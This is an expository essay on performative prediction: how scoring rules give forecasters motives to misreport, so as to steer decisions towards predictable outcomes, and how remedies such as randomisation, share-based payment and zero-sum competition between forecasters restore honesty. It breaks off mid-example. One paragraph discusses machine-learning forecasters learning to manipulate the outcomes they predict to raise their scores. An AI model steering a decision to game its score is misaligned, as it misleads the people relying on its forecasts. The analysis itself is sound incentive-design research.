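# Backward Induction by Forecasters Whose Predictions Guide a Decision

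## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is forecasting in which the forecast affects the outcome it is about. Inflation forecasts change how people spend, which changes inflation, and crime forecasts change where police patrol, which changes crime. The difficulty is greatest when someone asks for a forecast in order to act on it. A decision maker with many options can divide them into groups and ask forecasters what will happen if the choice falls in each group. The decision maker then picks a group and repeats the question within it, while the forecasters work out the later choices in advance and report accordingly. Whether they have reason to report truthfully depends on how the decision maker scores them, and the standard scoring methods assume that forecasts have no effects.

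Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper on machine-learning models whose predictions shift the data they predict. The philosopher J. L. Austin had used "performative" in 1962 for utterances that aim to bring about an action rather than describe something.

### A hospital with a threshold

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to every patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

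Suppose the hospital rewards its forecaster by the quadratic score, −(p − o)², where p is the reported probability of death and o is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. A perfect forecast scores 0 and everything else scores less. The quadratic score is a strictly proper scoring rule: reporting one's true probabilities is the only way to maximise the expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. To see this, let q be the true chance of death. With probability q the forecaster loses (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q the forecaster loses p². The expected loss is therefore

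q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for error, and it is zero only when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty for uncertainty. It is largest, at 0.25, when death and survival are equally likely, and it shrinks to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A forecaster who cannot influence q can reduce only the first term, and does best by forecasting honestly. A forecaster who can influence q can also improve the score by making the outcome more predictable.

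In the hospital the report does move q:

| Report | Extra care? | True chance of death | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 90% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| just above 70% | yes | 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

If the forecaster reports a 70% or lower chance of death, the patient gets no extra care and the true chance is 90%, so higher reports in this range score better. Any report above 70% triggers the care, which lowers the true chance to 20% and makes the report more than 50 points too high. A lone forecaster who wants the best score therefore reports exactly 70%. The hospital then withholds the care, and nine in ten of these patients die, when only two in ten would have died with it.

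Most of the gap between 0.13 and 0.41 comes from error, which might be blamed on the clumsy threshold. The rest would remain under a better decision rule. Even a forecaster who reported the exact probability in both cases would expect to lose 0.09 on an untreated patient and 0.16 on a treated one, because it is easier to predict the outcome for a patient who will almost surely die than for one who will probably live. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the score an honest forecaster expects (where higher is better) is a strictly convex function of the true probabilities, so it is never flat and curves upward towards the extremes. If the rule is asymmetric, the lowest point can be somewhere other than even odds.

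The table shows that a person whose pay depends on the score has enough motive to exploit this. Whether a machine-learning model would do so depends on its training. Hudson points out that ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to fit recorded outcomes, would not settle on 70% here. While the forecasts are below the threshold, recorded mortality is 90%, and training pushes the forecasts up. Once they cross it, the patients get care, recorded mortality is 20%, and training pushes the forecasts down again. According to Hudson, the behaviour could still arise if a model searches among possible reports for the one with the best expected score, if developers and markets select among many models by their scores, or if a model that learned from historical data behaves differently in a setting where it has influence. Hudson's own experiments do not test how likely these are,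 since they build the influence into the training signal directly.

### Forecasts that come true

One might ask the forecaster for a report that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, which is a more modest goal than the best score. Let f(p) be the true chance of death once the hospital has seen the report p. A report that stays correct is a fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p. The hospital has no fixed point, because any report up to 70% produces a mortality of 90% and any report above 70% produces a mortality of 20%, so no report equals the mortality it produces.

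Economists met this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a published forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon replied with a fixed-point theorem from topology, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Their argument requires only that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). When the outcome is plotted against the forecast for a single probability, a continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast. The argument does not cover the hospital, because its curve jumps over the diagonal at 70%.

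A forecaster who may randomise does not need outcomes to respond continuously to forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, across a chosen collection of statistical checks, however abruptly the outcomes respond. In the hospital example, if the only check is the overall average, the forecaster can randomly pick five patients in every seven to receive a forecast of 70% and give the other two slightly more than 70%. The five die at a rate of 90% and the two at a rate of 20%, which makes 70% overall, as forecast. These forecasts are useless to the hospital, which treats two patients in seven at random and loses far more patients than it has to. Perdomo makes the similar general point that forecasts can pass such checks and explain none of the variation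 in outcomes.

So agreement between forecast and outcome is a weak requirement, though still a useful one, since a decision maker can do little with numbers that bear no known relation to the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a strictly proper rule does not in general lead the forecaster to a fixed point, even where one exists. For any strictly proper rule and any report that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a response f whose only fixed point is that report, but under which a different report scores higher. This can happen even when the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does. If the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no report short of certainty is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report.

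A forecaster can nearly always reduce its loss by moving its report slightly away from a fixed point. The error is zero at the fixed point, and the penalty for error grows with the square of the departure, so a small departure adds very little. The same departure changes how certain the outcome is roughly in proportion to its size, so a small move in the direction that makes the outcome more certain usually lowers the total loss. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the exact balance between the two effects. Honest reporting is optimal only in knife-edge cases, such as when the outcome does not respond to the report at all around the fixed point.

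Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and nervous depositors read it. The true chance of a run is 16% plus one fifth of the published figure. The honest forecast is 20%, because publishing it makes the true chance 20%. Its expected loss under the quadratic score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the newspaper publishes 10% instead, the true chance falls to 18% and the expected loss is 0.08² + 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.154, the lowest that any report can achieve. The best-scoring report therefore understates the risk by eight percentage points, because a lower figure calms depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error of a best-scoring report is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 50%. Here that bound is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the newspaper's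 error.

The paper's own version of the bank run is worse than the eight-point case. The probability of a run is a curved function of the published forecast, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could publish 10% and be accurate. Yet it gets its best expected quadratic score by reporting that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability 94.6%, giving an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either the 10% or the 90% fixed point.

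A better scoring rule can partly fix this when there are two outcomes. If there is a limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast, some strictly proper rules make the error of the best report as small as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this guarantee makes the stakes extremely uneven. A human expert might have millions of dollars riding on accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. The guarantee doesn't cover the hospital, because a jump has no limit on its steepness. With three outcomes, no proper rule gives the guarantee. Some error must remain, and for weak influence it grows at least in proportion to the influence. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly drawn linear responses, the average distance between the reported distribution and the true one was 0.10. These are toy responses, and how far real forecasts would go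 wrong depends on influences that nobody has measured in this way.

Another option is to stop the forecaster from optimising its influence. The forecaster adjusts its forecast while treating the outcomes as fixed, publishes the new forecast, observes the new outcomes and adjusts again. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, but which fixed point they reach depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, a newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Both final forecasts are accurate, but under one of them the bank will probably fail.

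### A forecast for each option

The hospital's forecast is supposed to both guide the doctors' decision about whether to intervene and describe what happens after they have decided. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) describes intensive care monitoring models whose predictions are meant to trigger an action that will make them false, and notes that one can read such a model as predicting the risk under the policy that would hold without it. On that reading, 90% is the right answer for Hudson's patient because it is the risk without extra care. The hospital makes a mistake if it gives the care and then marks the forecaster down because the patient lived.

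A conditional forecast predicts the outcome if the decision maker takes a specified action. The forecaster now reports two probabilities, 20% with care and 90% without, and the hospital gives the care based on these. It later scores the 20% forecast against what happened and leaves the 90% forecast unscored, since nobody will learn what would have happened to this patient without care.

This seems to remove the problem. Hudson's reason is that the forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's reaction, and each forecast in the pair already takes that reaction as given. A patient who receives the care has a 20% chance of death whatever the forecaster reports. The response f is now constant, so it has exactly one fixed point and no jump, and a strictly proper rule rewards the forecaster only for reporting that point. The hospital can also drop its threshold. It no longer has to guess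 from one risk figure whether treatment would help, because the difference between the two forecasts is the effect of the treatment.

However, the argument has a gap because it holds the action fixed, while the forecaster can influence it. The hospital uses the two forecasts to choose an action, and only the forecast for that action can be checked against a result, so a lone forecaster can gain by misreporting the other. The argument also assumes that the forecasts affect the outcome only through the hospital's choice. That assumption fails if a patient reads them and becomes discouraged, or if another forecaster reports later and responds to them.

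### Choosing in two steps

Conditional forecasts also need a list of actions, and "extra care" is hardly a single action. Suppose the doctors must first decide between surgery and drugs, and only afterwards choose the particular operation or drug. The chance of death is 10% with a keyhole operation, 50% with an open operation, 25% with one drug and 30% with the other. Before the first decision, the hospital asks for two conditional forecasts, the chance of death if the doctors choose surgery and the chance of death if they choose drugs.

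The answers to both questions depend on what the doctors will do next. A forecaster who treated the two operations as equally likely, and the two drugs likewise, would report 30% for surgery and 27.5% for drugs. The hospital would then choose drugs and forgo the best treatment it has.

Backward induction means working out the last choice first, and then each earlier choice given the ones that follow it. If the doctors choose surgery, they will then compare 10% with 50% and pick the keyhole operation, so the forecast for surgery is 10%. If they choose drugs, they will then pick the better drug, so the forecast for drugs is 25%. The hospital compares these two forecasts and chooses surgery, and then the keyhole operation, which is the best of the four options.

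The two numbers at the first step are category forecasts. A category is a set of actions among which the decision maker will choose later, and a category forecast is a conditional forecast for the whole set. It depends on what the forecaster expects the doctors to do, which may differ from what they ought to do. If the forecaster expects them to choose well, the category forecast equals the forecast for the best action in the category, and the hospital can compare two groups of treatments by their best members. But if the only surgeon on duty can perform just the open operation, the correct forecast for surgery is 50%, and the hospital does better with drugs.

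That dependence means a forecast can again change the probability it forecasts. This could not happen with a fully specified action, but it can within a category of actions, because the later choice among them can depend on the earlier forecast. Suppose the hospital reads a forecast of 50% for surgery, considers surgery anyway, and meanwhile sends its keyhole team to another ward. Then 50% was a correct forecast. If the forecaster had reported 10%, the team would have stayed, and 10% would have been correct too.

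## Why a single forecaster misreports the options

Conditional forecasts help a decision maker only if the forecaster has reason to report them honestly. A single forecaster may lack that reason even when the actions are fully specified rather than grouped into categories. The decision maker never scores the forecasts for options not taken, so the forecaster can misstate them without penalty.

In the intensive care unit, if the forecaster honestly reports a 20% chance of death with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital gives the extra care, and the forecaster's expected loss under the quadratic score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 95% with extra care and 90% without it, extra care appears more dangerous, so the hospital withholds it and scores the accurate 90% forecast. The expected loss falls to 0.09. The false 95% forecast is never scored, because no patient of this type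 receives the extra care.

An audit of the scored forecasts would not catch the lie, because nine in ten of the patients given a 90% chance of death do die.

The forecaster in this example prefers outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not the patient dies. If the care cut the chance of dying to 5%, the expected penalty for an honest forecast would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is less than 0.09, so the forecaster would want the patient treated. The hospital gets bad advice when the better option has the less certain result.

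Paying forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts gives them a different motive to steer the decision. In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the decision maker opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action that looks best, and cancels the other markets. In the scoring-rule version, each participant earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster to report agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

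If this forecaster corrects the solar figure and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind, and the forecaster earns nothing, having made no improvement to the wind figure. If the forecaster corrects solar and also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score. The company then has a one-in-three chance of a profit instead of the two-in-five chance it could have had. Here the forecaster steers the company towards the option with the largest error to correct, regardless of how predictable its result is.

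### Othman and Sandholm's theorem

Othman and Sandholm first analysed the problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. They use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero.

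An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to choose the first action and expects to score ln 0.5 = −0.693. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for the first action and the true probability for the second leads the decision maker to choose the second. This raises the expected score to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 but halves the chance of the good outcome.

The theorem covers every symmetric scoring rule, not only the log score. It uses three definitions:

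- Under the *max rule*, the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast they like best, with no element of chance.
- A scoring rule is *symmetric* if relabelling the actions or the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged. A forecaster who gave 70% to what happened then earns the same whether it was good or bad.
- A scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper* if complete honesty maximises the expected score, and if every report that maximises it leads to the truly best action and states that action's true probabilities. Lies about the other actions may go unpunished, but they must not pay.

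Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the decision maker uses the max rule.

A case with two outcomes shows why, if the score depends only on the forecast for the action taken. Let G(q) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when that action has probability q of a good outcome. The rule must be strictly proper for the action taken, so G is strictly convex. Symmetry requires G(q) = G(1 − q), because swapping the names of the two outcomes turns q into 1 − q. G is therefore lowest at 0.5, so G(0.25) is greater than G(0.5). In the example, an honest forecaster expects G(0.5). A forecaster who reports a probability below 0.25 for the better action leads the decision maker to take the other one, and so expects G(0.25), which is higher under any symmetric rule.

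The gap can be much wider when there are many outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a best action that makes m outcomes equally likely and a poor action that always leads to one bad outcome. They use the Brier score, a quadratic score that works for any number of outcomes and has a maximum of 1. An honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the poor one. With ten outcomes, the forecaster therefore scores ten times as much on average by recommending the poor action.

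The hospital might try to offset the penalty for uncertainty, so that the forecaster no longer cares how predictable the patient is. But the hospital does not know the true chance of death, so it has to calculate the offset from the reported chance p, by adding p(1 − p) to the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% then does best by reporting 35%, because the offset is larger for reports closer to 50%. Every such attempt must fail, because if honest reporting is always the forecaster's single best choice, the expected score is a strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief and so cannot be constant.

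The proof uses symmetry at only one step, and the theorem need not hold for an asymmetric rule. Under such a rule, G can rise steadily as the good outcome goes from impossible to certain. A forecaster scored this way prefers the same action as the decision maker. But somebody has to build the ranking of outcomes into the scoring rule. This is easy for survival and death, but a forecast about a new law or a company's strategy may cover thousands of possible outcomes, and the rule would need a value for each. Hudson insists on symmetry for this reason, and points out that specifying one's values is a well-known obstacle in aligning AI systems. With a symmetric rule, the decision maker still has to compare the forecasts and choose, but the scoring requires only a record of what happened.

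### Giving every option a chance

The decision maker could instead give up the max rule and give every option some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested against a result. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed that this can create an exact incentive for honesty if each score is divided by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

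Let d(a) be the probability that the decision maker takes action a, and let P(a) be the reported forecast for that action. Let Q(a, o) be the probability that the forecaster really gives to outcome o under a, and let s be any ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. If the decision maker takes a and sees o, the forecaster receives s(P(a), o) / d(a). The expected payment is

Σₐ d(a) Σₒ Q(a, o) · s(P(a), o) / d(a) = Σₐ Σₒ Q(a, o) · s(P(a), o).

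The probabilities d(a) cancel. The right-hand side is the total the forecaster would expect if the decision maker could try every option and score every forecast. Honest forecasts maximise each term of that sum. The forecaster can still influence which action the decision maker favours, but gains nothing from doing so.

Suppose the hospital chooses the option that looks better with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.16 on the forecast with care and 0.09 on the forecast without it, for a total of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that patients given care have a 95% chance of dying still makes the hospital prefer to withhold it. But one patient in a hundred now receives care anyway, and the hospital multiplies the loss on that patient by 100. The lie therefore raises the expected loss by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625, to 0.8125.

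Obtaining this honesty causes seven more deaths per thousand patients. Overall mortality is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 20.7%, compared with 20% if every patient received the care.

The payments also become erratic. If an untreated patient survives after an honest forecast of 90%, the forecaster loses 81 points instead of 0.81. The algebra assumes a forecaster who cares only about the average payment, but most people would also care how much their pay varies. Cutting the 1% chance to 0.1% would save most of the seven lives, but the forecaster would then lose 810 points for the same outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

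The budget limits how small the probabilities can be. Each action's probability must be at least its worst-case payment before scaling, divided by the budget. The decision maker can give any remaining probability to the favourite. If the worst case is one unit for every action and the budget is 100 units, each action needs a probability of at least 1%. With more than 100 actions, these minimums add up to more than 100%, so no version of the scheme is affordable. The method is therefore least practical when there are very many options.

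A decision maker who wants a strict incentive for honesty about every option must randomize, whatever the scoring rule. Suppose one action has no chance of selection, and two forecasters disagree only about that action. Any given report earns both of them the same expected score, because the action they disagree about never contributes to it. No scoring rule can then make the truth the uniquely best report for each of them. This result holds whether or not the scoring rule is symmetric, and it concerns honesty about every option, whereas Othman and Sandholm's result concerns only the best action and the forecast for it.

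A decision maker may find it hard to promise such randomness. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a project manager hires one of two developers after seeing forecasts of who will finish on time. The scheme requires the manager to risk hiring the slower developer, which Chen and colleagues concede is "simply not credible behavior". The hospital would have to refuse care to a patient who needs it if the random draw selected no care. If the forecaster expects the doctors to overrule the draw, the real chance of no care is zero and the forecast for it goes unscored again. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they will act, although the division requires them. When training a machine-learning model, an option with a one-in-a-million chance would come up about once in a million rounds, so the model would need an enormous amount of data to learn from the rare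 penalties.

If all the options are tolerable, these drawbacks may be acceptable, because the decision maker gets honest probabilities for every outcome of every option. The method also extends to markets with many forecasters, provided that each considers only the score for their current report. A forecaster who reports more than once may still mislead the others early on to profit from correcting them later. Running such a market through ordinary trading is awkward, because the scaled scores require contracts with variable payouts or large upfront costs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) addresses this problem.

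### Paying for results

A decision maker who will not choose at random can instead give up symmetry and pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer study a forecaster who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision maker follows the recommendation and pays the forecaster based on the prediction and the actual outcome. They call this kind of payment rule a decision scoring rule.

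In the simplest example, the decision maker gives the forecaster a fixed share in their success, such as one dollar for each unit of utility. The forecaster then wants to recommend the best action, but has no reason to reveal how good it is. To learn that too, the decision maker can sell shares at a rising price. The forecaster buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the number bought reveals how much utility the forecaster expects.

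In one such rule the forecaster reports an expected utility m and receives m shares for a total price of m²/2. If the utility turns out to be y, the forecaster earns my − m²/2. With a true expected utility of μ, the expected payment is

mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The second term penalises a false report and is zero when m equals μ. The first term rises with μ as long as utilities are positive, so the forecaster also wants the action with the highest expected utility. In the hospital example, survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. Honestly advising the hospital to give the care yields an expected utility of 0.8 and earns the forecaster 0.32. Steering the hospital away from the care yields an expected utility of 0.1 and earns at most 0.005. The hospital therefore treats every patient of this type, and mortality stays at 20%.

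Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every decision scoring rule that rewards honest recommendations works by giving the forecaster shares or selling them at prices that don't depend on the recommended action. Such a rule can strictly reward the forecaster for revealing the best action and that action's expected utility, but nothing else.

With two outcomes, the expected utility determines the probabilities, so the hospital loses no information about the recommended treatment. With three, it can lose a lot, because very different probabilities can give the same expected utility. Suppose full recovery counts as 1, lasting disability as 0.5 and death as 0. A treatment with even odds of recovery and death has an expected utility of 0.5. So does a treatment that leaves 98% of patients disabled, with 1% recovering and 1% dying. A forecaster who recommends the first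 treatment can describe it as the second and expect the same pay, even though many patients would want to know which one they faced.

The hospital could add a bonus for accurate probabilities, but this would again give the forecaster a reason to steer the decision. Suppose the forecaster receives one share plus 0.1 times the Brier score. A treatment with a 51% chance of recovery and a 49% chance of death is worth 0.51 in utility and about 0.05 in bonus. A treatment that always leaves the patient disabled is worth 0.50 in utility and 0.10 in bonus, so the forecaster recommends it despite its slightly lower utility.

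If the hospital cuts the bonus to 0.01 times the Brier score, the forecaster again prefers the better treatment, by 0.515 to 0.51. The forecaster could still recommend the worse treatment if the two were closer. But the expected Brier scores of two honest forecasts differ by less than 1, so the forecaster never gives up more than 0.01 of utility to earn a larger bonus. A decision maker who can accept small mistakes can therefore get the full probabilities for the recommended action, provided that the forecaster responds to such a small reward.

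The share rule still does not reward the forecasts for the other actions. The forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, but has little reason to study those actions beyond making sure that they are worse. The rule also assumes that the decision maker wants to maximise expected utility. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker can elicit the preferred action from a single forecaster if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over forecasts. Expected utility meets this condition because it is linear, and therefore convex, in the probabilities.

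Hudson's main objection is that the decision maker has to specify a utility function. However, the payment only requires them to value the outcome that happened, and they can do this afterwards. Hudson notes that the method can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or their ability to report them honestly. A forecaster whose pay depends on the decision maker's reported satisfaction would gain by recommending an action that leaves the decision maker easy to please. A symmetric rule doesn't create this incentive, because the payment doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the outcome.

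Shares are also a poor reward for useful information. A hospital that already knew the care was best would still owe its forecaster 0.32 per patient on average for confirming it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the problem persists with several forecasters. In general, no rule that guarantees good recommendations can pay forecasters in proportion to how far they change the decision maker's mind, or let any of them profit from the project's failure, as short sellers do. The decision maker can instead set each forecaster's share in advance, based on how valuable that forecaster's information is likely to be. If gathering the information is expensive, the share must also be large enough to make the effort worthwhile. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, looks for the best payment scheme when the decision maker never learns what the information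 cost.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The forecasters so far have cared only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers one who also benefits directly from a particular decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and will otherwise hire a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it, so under an ordinary scoring rule the forecaster still has a motive to exaggerate the chance of rain.

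Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, a payment designed to form a strictly proper score when added to the forecaster's private benefit. If the kickback is worth k, the mayor can pay the usual score for accuracy, plus k whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. The forecaster then receives k wherever the ceremony is held, so only accuracy affects the total.

This requires the mayor to know what the kickback is worth. Boutilier shows that a rough estimate still limits how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor will lose. Suppose the mayor uses the quadratic score and underestimates the kickback by 0.01. Shifting a report by x lowers the forecaster's expected score by x², so the forecaster will exaggerate only when the true chance of rain is less than ten percentage points below the mayor's threshold, where the park and the hall are close to equally good.

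Unlike the hospital, the mayor can score the forecast after either decision, because the ceremony's location does not affect whether it rains. If the hospital's forecaster owned shares in the company that supplies the care equipment, a compensation rule could offset that interest, but the hospital still could not score the forecast for the option it rejected.

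## How competition between two forecasters removes the motive to steer

A lone forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards predictable outcomes, and the hospital cannot offset this advantage without knowing the true chance of death. A second forecaster can provide the correction if they know that chance. When a patient is hard to predict, both forecasters will score badly, and the hospital can base each one's pay only on the difference between their scores.

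Hudson proves that this comparison avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem, which applies to a single forecaster. With two or more forecasters, the decision maker can keep a symmetric scoring rule, choose the best option without randomizing, and get an honest forecast for it. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every option.

### The scoring rule and the decision rule

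Under zero-sum scoring, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Let a be the action taken, Q(a) the true probabilities of its outcomes, and Pᵢ(a) the forecast that forecaster i gave for it. Let s(P, Q) be the expected score of reporting P when the truth is Q, under any ordinary symmetric and strictly proper scoring rule. With n forecasters, forecaster i expects

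Sᵢ = s(Pᵢ(a), Q(a)) − [1/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(Pⱼ(a), Q(a)).

With two forecasters this is simply one score minus the other, so whatever one gains the other loses.

The quadratic score shows what the subtraction does. Both forecasters face the same patient, so the penalty for uncertainty is the same for both and cancels. If the true chance of death is q, and the forecasters report p₁ and p₂, only the penalties for error remain:

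S₁ = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The first forecaster still wants to be accurate and gains when the second one errs, but an unpredictable patient no longer puts either of them at a disadvantage.

The decision maker also needs a way to choose when the forecasters disagree. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives, then takes the option that looks best. The hospital would judge each treatment by the lowest chance of death that either forecaster reports for it.

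### Why the best option wins

The theorem describes equilibria, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can raise their expected score by changing only their own report.

In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of exactly zero. A forecaster who tells the truth about every option never expects less than zero, because under a strictly proper rule no rival can expect to outscore the truth, whichever action the decision maker takes. Anyone who expected less than zero would therefore switch to the truth. Since the scores always add up to zero, nobody can expect more than zero either. So a set of reports cannot be an equilibrium if any forecaster could expect a positive score by changing their report. The rest of the proof shows that some forecaster could do this whenever the decision maker would choose the wrong action.

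Suppose first that some forecast makes an option look better than the best option really is. The decision maker will then take an option whose most favourable forecast overstates its value. The other forecaster can report the truth about that option. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker ignores the less favourable report, takes the option anyway, and scores both forecasts. The honest forecaster earns more than zero, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

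Now suppose a forecaster makes the best option look worse than it is. A rival can report the truth about it. The previous step ruled out forecasts that make any other option look better than this, so the decision maker takes the best option. The honest rival again earns more than zero.

In equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option, and every forecast makes that option look exactly as good as it is. With many possible outcomes, a forecast could do this even with false probabilities. But a rival could then report the true probabilities without changing the decision, and would earn more than zero. Every forecaster must therefore report the true probabilities for the best option. An equilibrium exists because if everyone is honest about every option, nobody can do better than tie.

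In the hospital example, the true chance of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. The table gives the expected quadratic scores when the forecasters are honest except where stated:

| Reports | Hospital's choice | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | care | 0 | 0 |
| First claims 95% with care | care | −0.5625 | +0.5625 |
| Both claim 95% with care | no care | 0 | 0 |
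| First claims 10% without care | no care | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Both claim 10% without care | no care | 0 | 0 |

The lie that worked for a lone forecaster fails against a competitor. If the first forecaster claims 95% mortality with care and the second reports 20%, the hospital acts on the 20%, gives the care and scores both forecasts. The first forecaster loses (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625. If both tell this lie, the hospital withholds the care and both have an expected score of zero, but either could gain 0.5625 by reporting the honest 20% instead.

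If both forecasters instead pretend that untreated patients do well, either can gain 0.64 by correcting the figure to 90%. The patient still goes untreated, because the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast, but the correction penalizes the other forecaster for lying.

The fourth row shows the main danger of the optimistic rule. If one forecaster wrongly claims 10% mortality without care, the hospital withholds care even when the other forecaster says 90%. The expected loss of 0.64 should deter a forecaster who knows the truth and cares about the score, but it doesn't protect patients when a forecaster is mistaken.

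Payments vary from patient to patient but stay small. Suppose the first forecaster lies and puts the chance of death at 95%, while the second honestly says 20%. The liar gains 0.64 points on the one treated patient in five who dies and loses 0.86 on each of the four who live. No quadratic payment can exceed one point in either direction, whereas a forecaster under the randomised scheme could lose 81 points on one patient.

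### Forecasts for the options not taken

Honesty about rejected options doesn't lower a forecaster's score, but many lies about them don't either. If both forecasters correctly predict that 20% of patients will die with care, and one falsely predicts that all will die without it, the hospital still gives the care and never scores the false prediction.

There is some limit on these errors, because a bad enough report for a rejected option gives a rival a reason to get that option chosen. Suppose the hospital must choose between the two drugs from the earlier example, with death rates of 25% and 30%. If one forecaster reports 60% for the worse drug, the rival can report just under 25% for it, and the hospital then gives that drug. The rival's forecast is off by five points and the first forecaster's by thirty, so the rival earns about 0.30² − 0.05² = 0.0875.

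Because of this threat, each forecast for the worse drug must lie between 25% and 35% in equilibrium. In general, with two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error in the forecast for a rejected option can reach but not exceed the true gap between that option and the best one. Forecasts are therefore accurate for options that are nearly as good as the best, but may be inaccurate for terrible ones. Untreated patients are 70 points worse off than treated ones, so the forecast for them could be anything from just above 20% to 100%.

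Hudson notes that the choice of scoring rule changes the limit. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who rules out something that then happens, so a claim that all untreated patients will die could not be made in equilibrium. But the improvement may be small, because in this example a forecaster could still claim that only one untreated patient in a million will live. A decision maker can therefore conclude that a rejected option is worse than the chosen one, but should not rely on the exact forecast for the rejected option.

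In theory, a decision maker can get honest forecasts for every option and still take the best one with certainty. Under Hudson's disagreement-seeking rule, the decision maker takes an option on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one, and takes the best option only if they agree about everything. So when only one forecaster lies, the decision maker takes an option that tests the lie. Hudson proves that complete honesty is the only equilibrium, but also points out that the rule is fragile. If one forecaster says 90% for untreated patients and the other says 89%, and they agree about treated patients, the hospital has to withhold treatment.

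### Averaging the forecasts

A hospital may find it hard to follow the optimistic rule when the forecasters disagree, because it has to ignore the less favourable forecast for each treatment. Averaging the forecasts for each treatment uses the information in both. Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring also works with the averaging rule if there are exactly two forecasters and the decision maker's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers prospect X to prospect Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it.

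The two drugs show why two forecasters are enough. Suppose both claim that the better drug kills every patient, and both honestly report 30% for the worse one. The hospital gives the worse drug. If one forecaster only corrects the figure for the better drug to 25%, its average is 62.5%, which still looks worse than 30%. But this forecaster can also claim that the worse drug kills everyone:

- better drug: (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%
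- worse drug: (30% + 100%)/2 = 65%

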